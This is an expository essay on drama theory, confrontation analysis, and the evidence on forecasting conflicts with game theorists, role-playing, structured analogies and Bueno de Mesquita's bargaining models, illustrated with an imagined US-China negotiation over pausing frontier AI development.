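*The arms race as a hypergame* (Bennett and Dando, 1982) takes a similar approach to the nuclear arms race. It presents several simple models with different perceptions that might lie behind each nation's behavior, rather than relying on a single explanation. An analyst who sees a country speeding up its AI program could likewise write hostile, distrustful and optimistic versions of that country's game, then ask what evidence would tell them apart.

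### From metagames to drama theory

Green repeats Bennett's 1995 list of four things missing from classic game theory: differing perceptions, change over time, the huge number of possible combinations of choices, and links between issues. Hypergames deal mainly with differing perceptions. The game theorist Nigel Howard studied for four decades how people in a conflict change the game itself.

He began in the 1960s with the metagame, the game that would exist if one player chose after the others, knowing their choices. Players can then have policies instead of single actions, including policies about each other's policies. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, suppose Country 2's policy is to match whatever Country 1 does, and Country 1's policy is to restrain if Country 2's policy is to match and to race otherwise. Both restrain and get 3. If Country 1 raced, Country 2 would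 match it and both would get 2. If Country 2 adopted any other policy, Country 1 would race, leaving Country 2 with 2 or 1. Neither gains by changing its policy alone, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium of this metagame.

Howard presented this as a way out of the dilemma in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. Harsanyi reviewed the book harshly, and the two argued in print. The difficulty is that two countries choosing once, in secret, can't react to each other's policies, so racing is still dominant. Howard's approach makes more sense for countries that talk before they act and try to convince each other of what they will do.

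Howard also worked on real disputes, including the Vietnam War and nuclear proliferation. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) wrote that he had been mistaken to hope game theory might be redirected toward applications, but he named Howard among the notable exceptions.

By the late 1980s, Howard was mainly interested in threats and promises that people would rather not carry out. Many game theorists disregard such threats because a rational player wouldn't act on them. Howard thought emotion could make them believable. An angry government might prefer a costly fight to giving in, at least for a while. He and several colleagues set out this idea as drama theory in the early 1990s. In this theory, a payoff table describes one moment in a story. Under pressure, the characters may change their preferences, think of new options or bring in other parties. When the talking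 stops, each character decides calmly whether to do what it said it would, and ordinary game theory applies again.

### Positions, threats and dilemmas

Confrontation analysis is the applied form of drama theory. Howard explains it in *Confrontation Analysis* (1999), a book for peacekeeping commanders published by the CCRP, a US Defense Department research program. The analyst lists each party's yes-or-no choices in an options table. A column for each party shows its position, which is what it wants everyone, including itself, to do. Another column shows the threatened future, which is what will happen if nobody gives way and every party does what it says it will.

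In one of Howard's examples, a local militia has set up a roadblock in a country where UN troops are keeping the peace. The UN commander demands that the militia take it down and threatens to have his troops remove it by force. The road would be open in either case, but if the troops removed the roadblock, local people might press the militia's leaders to resist the wider peace agreement, whereas the leaders' willing consent would strengthen it. A payoff table whose only outcomes were "open" and "blocked" would not show this difference.

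The options table records what the parties have told each other, whether or not they believe it, while a hypergame represents what each party privately thinks. If one side bluffs about having a weapon, the options table includes the weapon, but a hypergame includes it only in the games of players who think it exists.

Once the table is complete, the analyst looks for dilemmas, which are points where a party can't make its stand convincing or can't move the other side. The original version had six dilemmas, based on the parties' preferences. In 2007 Howard redefined them in terms of doubts and reduced them to three. In the table below, A is the party with the dilemma and B is the other party.

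| Dilemma | Original version | 2007 version |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | B prefers the threatened future to A's position, so A can't move it | A is sure that B will act against A's position |
| Rejection | A likes B's position at least as much as the threatened future, so its refusal isn't convincing | B doubts that A will act against B's position as it says it will |
| Threat | B doesn't believe A will carry out its threat when the time comes | Merged with rejection |
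| Positioning | A prefers B's position to its own | Dropped |
| Trust | A doubts that B will do its part of A's position | A doubts a promise by B that A wants B to keep |
| Cooperation | B doubts that A will do its own part of A's position | Dropped |

The original version applies easily to the games described earlier. In chicken, if each country demands that the other give way, both have a rejection dilemma, because each would rather give way than have both race. In a prisoner's dilemma, even if both countries propose mutual restraint, each has a trust dilemma, because the other would gain by racing alone.

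Howard made the change because he thought preferences matter here only because they make people doubt threats and promises, so an analyst might as well ask about the doubts directly. Bryant, in *Drama theory*, calls this perhaps the most significant change in the theory's history and says that it made the theory simpler and more powerful. A later version brings back the cooperation dilemma and adds another for threats too weak to move the other side.

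### How emotion and argument change the game

A party with a dilemma can give in or try to change the situation that created it. A government whose threat isn't believed might show anger, so that others think it would now accept the consequences of acting. It might instead take a friendly tone and look for an option that suits both sides. Howard thought emotion alone was rarely enough, because everyone knows that it fades. People support it with evidence and arguments about the common interest, which make it harder for them to back down later and easier for the other side to give way.

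His main example is a meeting near Belgrade in September 1995. The American negotiator Richard Holbrooke told Serbian president Slobodan Milosevic and Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladic that NATO would keep bombing Mladic's army unless he withdrew his guns from around Sarajevo. Mladic refused and Holbrooke left. Milosevic then warned Mladic that NATO would destroy his army, and Mladic agreed to withdraw the guns.

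Two years earlier, a similar threat had failed. Bosnian Serb leaders signed a peace plan after the envoy Cyrus Vance warned them of devastating American air strikes, but their parliament rejected it. The United States and its European allies then couldn't agree to carry out the threat. Howard explains their disagreement as a separate confrontation inside the Western alliance. The same kind of table can describe arguments between allies or between factions of one government, which is an advantage over models that treat each side as a single player.

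The evidence about emotion is much weaker. Howard writes that Holbrooke "must have expressed the anger" of the United States and other countries, which is an inference from the theory, not a report of the meeting. He adds that an expressionless face can convey anger, and later that Holbrooke may have shown no emotion to prove he was serious. If both rage and calm can make a threat believable, we can't use the meeting to test Howard's claim about emotion.

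### An illustration: negotiating a pause

The table below applies the method to imaginary talks between the United States and China about pausing frontier AI development. The positions are invented and don't describe either government's policy.

| Option | US position | Chinese position | Threatened future |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pauses | Yes | Yes | No |
| US cuts off chip exports | Open | No | Yes, but China doubts it |
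| China pauses | Yes | Yes | No |
| China admits inspectors | Yes | No | No |

"Open" means the United States is holding the option back as a threat, to use only if China refuses its terms. Both governments want a mutual pause, so a game with only two actions, race and restrain, would show them wanting the same outcome. The options table also shows that they disagree about inspectors.

Under the 2007 rules, the United States has two persuasion dilemmas, over inspectors and over the Chinese pause, because it has no doubt that China will refuse both if the talks fail. It also has a rejection dilemma over chips, because China suspects that the United States won't accept the losses to American chipmakers. The threat to throttle trade that Salib proposes would create the same dilemma if China thought the United States was bluffing. China has one persuasion dilemma, over the American pause.

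The United States could drop its demand for inspectors, or it could make its threat more believable, perhaps through a law that cut off exports automatically if the talks failed. If that convinced China, the rejection dilemma would disappear and China would have a persuasion dilemma over chips. China might then give in, or it might threaten to stop exporting a vital mineral, which would add a new row to the table.

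Alternatively, someone might suggest a new option, such as having inspectors from a third country check only that certain data centers are switched off, which might reveal fewer secrets. Suppose both governments accept and the United States promises to keep selling chips. They now agree on every row, but each faces a trust dilemma because the United States doubts that China will pause at hidden sites, and China doubts that the next US president will honor the promise on chips.

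The calculations about detection and false alarms are useful at this later stage, but they can't resolve the earlier one, when China is still refusing inspectors. An adviser who responds to that refusal by proposing a more accurate inspection system may be addressing the wrong dilemma, especially if China fears what accurate inspections would reveal.

The table doesn't show which of these paths the governments would take. Drama theory predicts only that they will try to get rid of their dilemmas, which they can do by escalating, compromising or inventing something the analyst never thought of.

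### A shared picture of the dispute

Hypergames and confrontation analysis are both what operational researchers call problem-structuring methods. These methods are for situations in which people disagree about what the problem is, so nobody can yet calculate the best solution. They produce a picture of the dispute that a group can discuss and correct. Howard called this kind of work political planning and said its main purpose was to improve decisions rather than solve problems.

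The picture is usually shared only within one side's team. Practitioners of confrontation analysis generally work for one party and hold that the parties to a dispute can't share a model of it. A negotiator is unlikely to want the other side to read a list of threats that her team might not carry out. A mediator can still use the method by asking each party which of the other's threats and promises it finds credible.

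In 1997, Britain's Defence Evaluation and Research Agency commissioned the research behind Howard's book to see how the method might help peacekeepers. Analysts have since used drama theory to study conflicts between health organizations and to design role-plays that prepare health managers for reorganizations. Confrontation Manager, a software package released in 2005, has been used mostly in defense. Many consulting cases are confidential, so the published ones may not be typical.

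General Rupert Smith, who commanded UN forces in Bosnia in 1995, wrote that Howard's ideas allowed him "for the first time" to understand his experiences within a theoretical model. He met Howard at a seminar in 1998, so his account is evidence that the method helped an experienced commander make sense of the past, but it doesn't show that the method would have helped him at the time. Howard reports in the preface to his CCRP book that commanders in Bosnia were already winning confrontations by adapting ideas from ordinary warfare. He believed his method would bring "striking improvements", but showing that would require comparing commanders who used it with others who didn't.

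### How far to trust the map

Researchers have done little to test either method. As late as about 2010, experiments on the basic claims of drama theory had barely begun. Green thinks both methods should, on the face of it, be more realistic than classic game theory and perhaps more accurate. But he points out that Bennett and McQuade (1996) used role-playing as the standard for testing drama theory's hypotheses about behavior. A match with role-players shows that the theory describes role-players, who may not behave like governments. And if role-playing is good enough to judge the theory, a forecaster could skip the theory and use role-playing directly, especially since it did better than game theorists in Green's own tests. The options table may still help clarify a disagreement, because it shows where the parties are stuck, while a role-play may show only what they decided.

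Software tests can't show whether analysts have described the players' perceptions correctly. Brumley checked HYPANT by comparing its results with Fraser and Hipel's published analyses. The results matched for the small cases, including the fall of France, but differed for three of the four players in a dispute with nine options over a water project in North Dakota. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the program did the calculations correctly.

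The most serious objection is that analysts supply those perceptions themselves. With the running numbers, an analyst can explain any outcome after seeing it. If both countries race, the analyst can say both believed that c was 1. If both restrain, the analyst can say both believed it was 2 and trusted each other. If only one races, the analyst can say they disagreed. These explanations are useful only if there is separate evidence of what each government believed. Fraser and Hipel modeled the Cuban missile crisis as an ordinary game, a first-level hypergame and a second-level hypergame, so even the number of levels can be the analyst's choice.

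Howard's 2007 version reduces this problem, because the parties express their positions, threats and doubts to each other and an observer can record them. The parties may still be lying, and the analyst still decides which options to include. Historians can sometimes learn about private perceptions from official papers decades later, but an analyst advising a government today has to rely on budgets, intelligence and interviews.

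Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts could provide some direct evidence. Before any discussion, each group could write down how much danger it thinks racing adds and what it expects the other group to write. If the Americans expected the Chinese to write 1 and the Chinese wrote 2, that would be a measured difference in perceptions, though the experts might only be repeating their governments' official views.

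## How well game theorists, role-players and experts forecast real conflicts

Even a good record of what American and Chinese experts believe about each other wouldn't tell an analyst what their governments will decide. She could ask a game theorist or a specialist for a forecast, or have people act out the negotiation and see how it ends. Between 2002 and 2011 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green, often working with J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School, published tests of how often each method picks the right outcome of a real conflict. (This is a different Armstrong from the one who helped write *Racing to the Precipice*.)

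### Six disguised conflicts

In 2002, Green compared three forecasting methods on six past conflicts, most with the names changed. Every forecaster used the same descriptions and chose the most likely decision from three to six options.

The first method was unaided judgment, in which people, mostly students, thought about a situation without any formal procedure. The second was to email the material to game theorists and ask for their predictions. The third was role-playing, in which each participant read one role and then the description, met the others in character, and negotiated for up to an hour or so. Each group's decision counted as one forecast, so 933 role-players produced 158 forecasts.

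One of the conflicts, Nurses Dispute, was a strike by nurses whose management had offered them a much smaller raise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. In each group, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. The outcome matched the real one in 18 of 22 groups. Two of the groups were made up of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Both were still arguing after an hour and a half, but chose the right option when asked how the dispute would have ended.

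Zenith Investment was a disguised version of a decision at British Steel, where managers with competing interests had to choose whether to buy two expensive new plants, one or none. The managers chose two, as did 10 of the 17 student groups. Ten of the 18 game theorists who made a forecast expected the managers to buy none.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
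|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' Protest (Dutch artists against their government) | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Distribution Channel (a manufacturer's proposal to sell appliances through supermarkets) | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| 55% Pay Plan (American football players against team owners) | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Zenith Investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Panalba Drug Policy (a drug company's board and its customers) | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
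| Nurses Dispute | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

The game theorists' lead over unaided judgment comes almost entirely from the Panalba conflict, where the role-players all played members of the company's board. Nobody represented the customers, so the two sides never interacted. On the other five conflicts, game theorists were right 28 percent of the time, unaided judges 27 percent and role-players 61 percent. Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time.

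Green offers a possible explanation from the economist Herbert Gintis, who held that people are calculating and self-interested in anonymous markets but behave quite differently when they interact strategically. If that is right, game theorists' forecasts should be most accurate for situations that involve little strategic interaction.

Scoring each forecast as right or wrong hides some useful near misses. In 55% Pay Plan, 15 of the 17 game theorists predicted a strike, but they split evenly between a short, a medium and a long one, and only the long one counted as correct. An owner who read their forecasts would still have been well warned of a strike. The role-players' poor score on Artists' Protest is similarly misleading, since 13 of their 14 decisions matched or came close to the actual one, in which the government gave in.

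### What the game theorists were doing

Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when they face a practical forecasting problem, so the study tested their professional judgment. It didn't require them to write down payoffs, solve for an equilibrium and submit the result, and Green later acknowledged that there was no evidence any of them had built a formal model.

The game theorists' own accounts suggest that many didn't use game theory to make their forecasts. Five economics students who knew nothing about the study read the game theorists' descriptions of how they had reached their forecasts and rated them from 0 to 10. The average was 2.6 for showing knowledge of game theory and 2.2 for applying it. Forecasts whose descriptions scored at least 3 for knowledge were right 48 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the rest, but with so few forecasts, chance could easily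 produce a gap of that size. The ratings may also understate how much game theory they used, because the descriptions were brief and the game theorists had little reason to demonstrate their expertise to someone who had recruited them for it.

Only 21 of the 558 people originally contacted took part. Most of those who gave a reason for declining said they were too busy, but six thought game theory was the wrong tool. One wrote that you can learn interesting things about a situation by recognizing it as a game of chicken, but that this doesn't let you predict what real players will do. Another four said they had too little information, and one of them explained that the descriptions lacked the detail about preferences and institutions needed to identify a model.

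Given these replies, the scores bear on a common practice in policy debates, in which a person trained in game theory reads about a dispute and says how it will probably end. They aren't a failure rate for the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, because nobody solved either game. Game theorists with over ten years' experience were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those with less than five years, and spending longer on a forecast made almost no difference to accuracy.

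### Conflicts that should have suited game theory

Two commentaries on the 2002 study, one by Paul Goodwin and one by Ido Erev, Alvin Roth and two colleagues, suggested that game theorists might forecast some kinds of conflict better than others. To test this, Green identified kinds of conflict that researchers had already tried to predict with game theory, including civil unrest, responses to a new competitor, disputes over a shared resource, and repeated dealings between a few parties who know each other well. The 2005 study added three conflicts of these kinds.

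Personal Grievance was an employee's dispute with a students' association over her pay grade. Telco Takeover was the 2001 bid by Alltel, an American telephone company, for a smaller rival, CenturyTel. Water Dispute took place in 1975, when Syria began filling a reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates and cut the flow of water to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on the border, Iraq threatened to bomb the dam, and Saudi Arabia tried to mediate. Syria eventually released more water.

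| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Telco Takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Water Dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Average of all eight conflicts with interaction | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The last row leaves out Panalba. It also includes extra student forecasts and half credit for a vague option in Distribution Channel, so some earlier scores changed. Game theorists averaged 39 percent on the new conflicts, compared with 26 percent on the other five, but over all eight they did no better than students using unaided judgment. By then Green and Armstrong were calling the third method simulated interaction, to make clear that people playing opposing parties have to deal with each other.

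An analyst can improve on these figures by running the simulation several times and taking the most common result. The most common simulated result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Green also asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists' forecasts 4.3 and options chosen at random 4.1.

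The people Green and Armstrong surveyed expected a different ranking. Before giving talks on the subject, the two researchers asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they thought each method would be. The median answers were 50 percent for game theorists, 40 percent for simulated interaction and 30 percent for novices using unaided judgment.

Expectations about how rational actors behave can lead people to ignore a good forecast. When New Zealand was about to split up its state electricity generator in 1999, executives at a competitor, Contact Energy, role-played the new market. They disregarded the result because the behavior they saw was so far from what they expected of rational companies. A manager later told Green that game theory had been "no help at all" and that the role-play had predicted what happened.

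### Expertise, analogies and imagined roles

People with experience of conflicts might forecast better than the game theorists, who were experts in a method. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tests this on eight conflicts. Experts who used only their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, almost exactly the students' score.

Experts did better when they had to use their experience systematically. The working-paper version, *Structured analogies in forecasting*, describes the procedure. Each expert lists as many similar past conflicts as possible, rates how similar each one is, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the present conflict. Someone else then uses a fixed rule to derive a forecast from these answers, so the expert can't overrule the analogies. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003), put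 the method's accuracy at 45 percent, and the 2007 paper put it at 46 percent.

Among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, accuracy rose to 60 percent, about as good as simulated interaction. This is encouraging but harder to interpret, because nobody assigned experts to that group at random. Conflicts that bring two analogies to mind may be more ordinary, and so easier to forecast. Having experts work together didn't improve accuracy.

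Negotiators are often advised to imagine themselves in each party's position, which is easier than acting out the conflict. Green and Armstrong (2011) tested this approach on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking*. Forecasts by 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, who counted as experts, were right 31 percent of the time, and those by second-year university students were right 33 percent of the time. Guessing at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60 percent of the time.

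That comparison is the best clue to why simulation works. Someone thinking alone about both sides has to work out how each would respond to the other at every step of a long negotiation. In a simulation, other people supply those responses, including the irritation and stubbornness that a solitary forecaster tends to leave out. But the studies compare whole methods, so they don't show which part of acting out a conflict improves the forecasts.

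### Objections to the comparison

In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) defended the first study and argued that its design had favored game theorists. The game theorists had volunteered, chosen which conflicts to forecast and taken as long as they liked, and they knew their names would be published, while many role-players were students in a class. To check whether the result depended on a single conflict, Armstrong removed Panalba and then each of the others in turn. Role-players still made 42 to 54 percent fewer errors than game theorists.

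Armstrong wasn't a neutral judge. Much of the data on role-playing and unaided judgment came from his own earlier experiments. He also discloses that, with the journal editor's permission, he told Green the paper would be accepted if it dealt reasonably with reviewers' substantive concerns, because he expected reviewers to reject such an unwelcome result. Anyone can repeat the checks with simple arithmetic from the published table, but his judgment that the biases favored game theory depends partly on his impartiality. For example, the game theorists who volunteered may have been the least busy instead of the best, which would have biased the results against game theory.

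Gary Bolton objected that role-playing depends on game theory, because someone needs to know game theory to design the role-play. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about another commentary by G. Wright, summarizes his objection. Designing a role-play does require deciding who the parties are, what each of them knows and where the story starts, and a modeler has to make these decisions too. But Green and Armstrong wrote their descriptions from news reports, a documentary, case histories and interviews, without constructing a game first. Bolton's point is stronger for a conflict that nobody has yet described well. He later supplied forecasts for the 2005 study.

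Wright suspected that game theorists had useful experience of conflicts but didn't see that it applied until they were in one themselves. If so, they might make excellent role-players. The published comparisons don't test this, because they compare game theorists' forecasts with those of role-players.

Erev, Roth and colleagues argue in a later paper that a single well-chosen example can prove a theory is sometimes wrong, but is a poor way to find out how useful an approximation the theory is. Green's studies improve on this by measuring how often forecasts are right. However, what we can learn from an average over conflicts depends on how they were chosen, and Green chose conflicts for which good information was available.

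In *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) replied to the commentators that none of their concerns threatened the conclusion. Green also argued that using game theory for purposes other than forecasting "may be ill founded" if the theory can't forecast.

This challenge is partly right. An adviser who uses a game to recommend a threat is relying on a forecast of how the rival will respond to it. But two officials can discover from a payoff table that they disagree about how much danger racing adds without forecasting Beijing's behavior. The challenge applies to them once they use the table to choose a policy.

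The reply called on advocates of game theory to replicate the research. None of the works discussed here reports a replication by an independent team, so the case for simulated interaction still rests on work by Green, Armstrong and their collaborators.

### Eight conflicts, one of them between states

The 105 simulated interactions in the 2005 study cover only eight conflicts. If ten groups agree about the Euphrates, that is strong evidence of how students resolve that one description, but little evidence about other disputes.

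Even so, eight conflicts are enough to show a large difference. Simulated interaction beat game theorists in all eight, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. If we treat the eight as a random sample of conflicts, a standard calculation gives simulation an average advantage of about 20 to 40 percentage points. Game theorists and students were equally accurate on average, but game theorists did better in five conflicts and worse in three, and by the same calculation the true difference could be as much as 15 points in either direction. The evidence that game theorists are no better than students is therefore weaker than the evidence that simulation is better than both.

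Water Dispute is the only one of the eight conflicts that was between two national governments. Game theorists did better on it than on any other conflict, and simulation had its smallest lead over them. Nine of ten role-playing groups were right, compared with six of eight game theorists, but these samples are too small to show which method forecasts better. Half of the students using unaided judgment were also right, perhaps because most people expect a border crisis to end short of war.

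The lists of options made the task easier for everyone. A forecaster with three options can guess correctly one time in three without reading the description, and knows that one of them is correct. All the lists except those for 55% Pay Plan and Nurses Dispute were compiled after the conflict had ended, when it was easy to include the actual outcome. For example, such a list given to a French officer in 1939 would have included an attack through the Ardennes.

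Matching a messy outcome to an option also takes judgment. For three of the eight conflicts, including Water Dispute, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. One complained that the supposedly correct option for the Euphrates implied that Iraq would get enough water, which wasn't part of the real decision.

### Forecasting a decision about AI

Simulated interaction suits forecasts of decisions that a few people will reach by dealing with each other, such as whether Chinese negotiators will accept inspectors at a particular round of talks. It is also affordable. Green estimated that ten role-plays with about six students each cost as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description of the conflict. Ten forecasts from game theorists would cost about the same.

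An options table like the one for the imaginary talks on a pause could supply much of the material for the role sheets, which would give each delegation its own position, its threats and its doubts about the other side. Writing the Chinese roles would be the hard part. In Nurses Dispute, a principal negotiator confirmed that the description was accurate, but an official in Beijing is unlikely to do the same. If the role sheet is wrong about what China's leaders fear, all ten groups will share the error, and their agreement will make the forecast look more reliable than it is.

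Analysts could deal with this by running the same talks with different role sheets, which would help clarify disagreements as well as forecast decisions. Suppose the Chinese delegation wants dominance in one version and merely distrusts American inspectors in another. If most groups reject inspections in both, people can agree on the forecast without agreeing on Beijing's motives. If the versions end differently, the forecast depends on which motive is right.

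The studies give much less reason to trust a role-play of the whole race to AGI, which involves many decisions over several years, some of them secret, by governments and companies whose leaders and technology will change. A group of students can't reproduce that in an hour, and small errors early in the story would change what came after. Structured analogies face a related problem because nobody has been through a race to AGI, whereas a former arms control negotiator has direct experience of something like a dispute over inspections.

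Green called for more tests on conflicts that were still unresolved. Talks about chip exports, inspections or international AI standards would provide such cases. Before the talks begin, researchers could list the possible outcomes, including an option for unforeseen ones, and publish forecasts from role-players, game theorists and country specialists. The record so far includes only one conflict between governments, the dispute over the Euphrates, and each round of talks would add another.

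## Game-based models built to forecast, and how they have scored

Green's experiments tested the judgment of game theorists. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita instead builds formal forecasting models, which the CIA has used. Experts describe the parties to a negotiation with a few numbers, rather than a payoff table, and a computer predicts how the bargaining will go.

### From expert scores to a forecast

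The experts first put the disputed question on a numerical scale. They then score each actor's position on that scale, its influence (how far it could persuade others if it tried) and its salience (how high a priority it gives the issue). For example, three actors in imaginary talks might disagree about data center inspections, on a scale from 0 (no inspections) to 100 (unlimited access).

| Actor | Position | Influence | Salience | Weight (influence × salience) |
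|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| Other governments | 40 | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| United States | 80 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The starting point is the weighted median, the position at which the running total of weights, counted from the low end, passes half. The weights add up to 110, so half is 55. China has 36, and the other governments bring the running total to 60 at position 40, so the median is 40. The weighted mean is 48. If the experts had put China's salience at 20 percent, the median would have risen to 80, the American position, but the mean only to 56.

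In the older of Bueno de Mesquita's two models, each actor then decides whether to challenge each of the others. Suppose the United States challenges China. The chance that China resists equals China's salience, 40 percent. If China resists, the odds of winning depend on how much support each side has. The other governments are slightly closer to China, so the United States wins 56 percent of the time.

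The simplest version ignores attitudes to risk and assumes that China won't move if left alone. The loser of a challenge moves 70 points toward the winner. The United States expects to gain 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × (0.56 − 0.44) × 70, or about 45 points, by challenging China. By the same reasoning, China expects to gain about 31 points by challenging the United States. Because both expect to gain, the model predicts a conflict between them. If only one expected to gain, the other would concede some or all of the distance. The process repeats from the actors' new positions after each round, and the forecast is the median position when the bargaining stops.

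*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes a newer version with a fourth score, for how willing each actor is to compromise. Actors are unsure whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise and whether it would fight back if coerced. They look only one round ahead, and the bargaining ends according to rules that Bueno de Mesquita calls arbitrary. These shortcuts let the model produce a single forecast where a game with many equilibria might allow several.

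### The case for the model

In one published application, the model was used to predict how long European Community governments would delay new emission standards for medium-sized cars. Ten governments wanted delays of between 4 and 10 years. The model predicted 8.35 years, or 9.05 if they were willing to negotiate a little longer, and they settled on 8.83. The weighted mean of the delays they wanted was 7.4 years and the weighted median was 7, so the bargaining calculations improved the forecast in this case.

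Some of the forecasts appeared in print years before the events. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita wrote that Khamenei and Rafsanjani would be able to dominate Iran's politics, with Khamenei slightly ahead. In 1989 Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president.

The best-known claim, that the model is right 90 percent of the time, comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst. In a profile quoted in the forum post *The New Nostradamus*, Feder says the agency tested the model on "scores of issues" before the events happened. Bueno de Mesquita puts the total at more than 1,700 cases, but concedes that most of the assessments include no explanation of how accuracy was measured.

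Green objected that the CIA analysts who supplied the scores were also right about 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replies that Green left out half of Feder's findings. The model and the analysts predicted the right direction equally often, but the model predicted the exact outcome about 60 percent of the time and the analysts half as often. When the two disagreed, the model was right. All of the model's data came from those analysts, so if Feder's figures are sound, experts know more than they can turn into a forecast by themselves.

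The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for showing how badly experts predict political events, objected that a 90 percent hit rate is no achievement when predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answers with a list of questions the model has addressed, such as who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini and whether the Soviet coup would fail. These questions don't look easy, but the CIA hasn't declassified the years in which it asked them, so outsiders can't tell how uncertain the answers were at the time. He also says that hundreds of forecasts appeared in peer-reviewed publications before the outcomes were known. Those are better evidence because anyone can check them.

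### Rebuilding the model

Checking how the model reaches its forecasts is harder. Bueno de Mesquita hasn't published the code, which his former firm owns, but he says his papers contain enough mathematics for anyone to build something close to it. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, of Australia's Department of Defence, reported an attempt to do so in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (2011). They pieced together formulas from papers published over almost three decades, correcting apparent errors and filling gaps.

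They tested the rebuilt model on the car emissions case. Two published charts show how Belgium and France stood toward the other countries, and the rebuilt model put every country in the correct quarter of both. This is a loose test, but a random guess would very rarely pass it. A third chart, for the Netherlands, matched only when they treated it as Luxembourg's, so they concluded that the original had the wrong label. They couldn't reproduce another example from 1997, and described their results as "wildly different". They may have misread the method, or the published description may be incomplete.

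Scholz and colleagues also found that the forecast doesn't settle on one value. Over eight rounds, the median delay in the rebuilt model was 8.4 years, then 9.9 for four rounds, then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. An analyst who already knew the outcome could make the model look very accurate by choosing which round to stop at. The results also changed a good deal with the assumed chance that a country keeps its position when nobody challenges it, and Bueno de Mesquita's papers give different values for that chance.

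The experts' scores can matter just as much. In the car emissions data, Britain wanted a ten-year delay and had a salience of 90. Raising its salience to 94 moves the starting median from 7 years to 10. Few experts could defend the difference between 90 and 94. To account for this, Bueno de Mesquita often runs the model many times with slightly different scores and reports a range.

### Comparing the model with an average

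Tetlock's harder objection is that individual experts are easy to beat, because averaging their opinions often does it. Similarly, the political scientist Achen found in 2006 that the weighted mean of governments' initial positions predicted the outcomes of a set of European Union decisions at least as well as any of the complex models he and his colleagues had tested.

Bueno de Mesquita later ran both of his models on the same 162 decisions and on nine others for which experts had scored willingness to compromise. The table gives the average error on a 100-point scale, assuming every government has equal influence.

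| Issues | Newer model | Older model | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 issues with complete data | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| 111 new issues | 23.4 | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| All 162 issues | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

The older model, which produced the CIA record, did worse than the weighted mean in every row. Bueno de Mesquita attributes this to the fact that European governments deal with each other constantly and trade votes, while he designed his models for disputes in which actors can coerce each other. His explanation is plausible, but it leaves open whether a weighted mean would also have done well on the CIA's cases.

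The newer model does better, beating the mean by about three points in the first two rows, which he considers closest to the model's intended use. On the full set the two roughly tie, though the model has a slightly lower median error (12.7 versus 14.4). When he replaced the compromise scores for the nine issues with a neutral 50, the average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2. Much of the accuracy in the first row therefore depends on a fourth piece of expert information that the weighted mean didn't use. A test of what the game itself contributes could give the weighted mean that information too, for example by counting stubborn governments more heavily.

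Bueno de Mesquita also compared the newer model with the assumption that nothing changes. The model used data from 1980 to predict the level of democracy in about 100 countries for each year up to 2008. From 1981 to 1990 its average error was 16 points, twice that of assuming no change. From 2001 to 2008 its average error was 19 points, compared with 29 for assuming no change. He says the model predicted changes too early, since many countries became more democratic after the Cold War. But he already knew how the Cold War had ended when he built this version, so the result is weaker evidence than a forecast published in 1980 would have been.

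### Predicting choices in the laboratory

In laboratory games, researchers can check predictions much faster, and the equilibrium is often a poor forecast. Tetlock's example is a contest in which *Financial Times* readers guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average won. If others guess at random, the average is 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22, and repeating the argument leads to the equilibrium, 0. The readers' guesses averaged around 18.

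Bueno de Mesquita replies that a clever reader would expect others to stop after a few steps. Averaging the guesses from the first four or five steps gives 17 to 20. But he chose the number of steps after seeing the answer, which a forecaster can't do.

Behavioral game theorists use earlier experiments to estimate the limits of people's reasoning. Some of their models assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. Others assume that people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would hurt them more. In one of these, quantal response equilibrium, players also allow for each other's mistakes.

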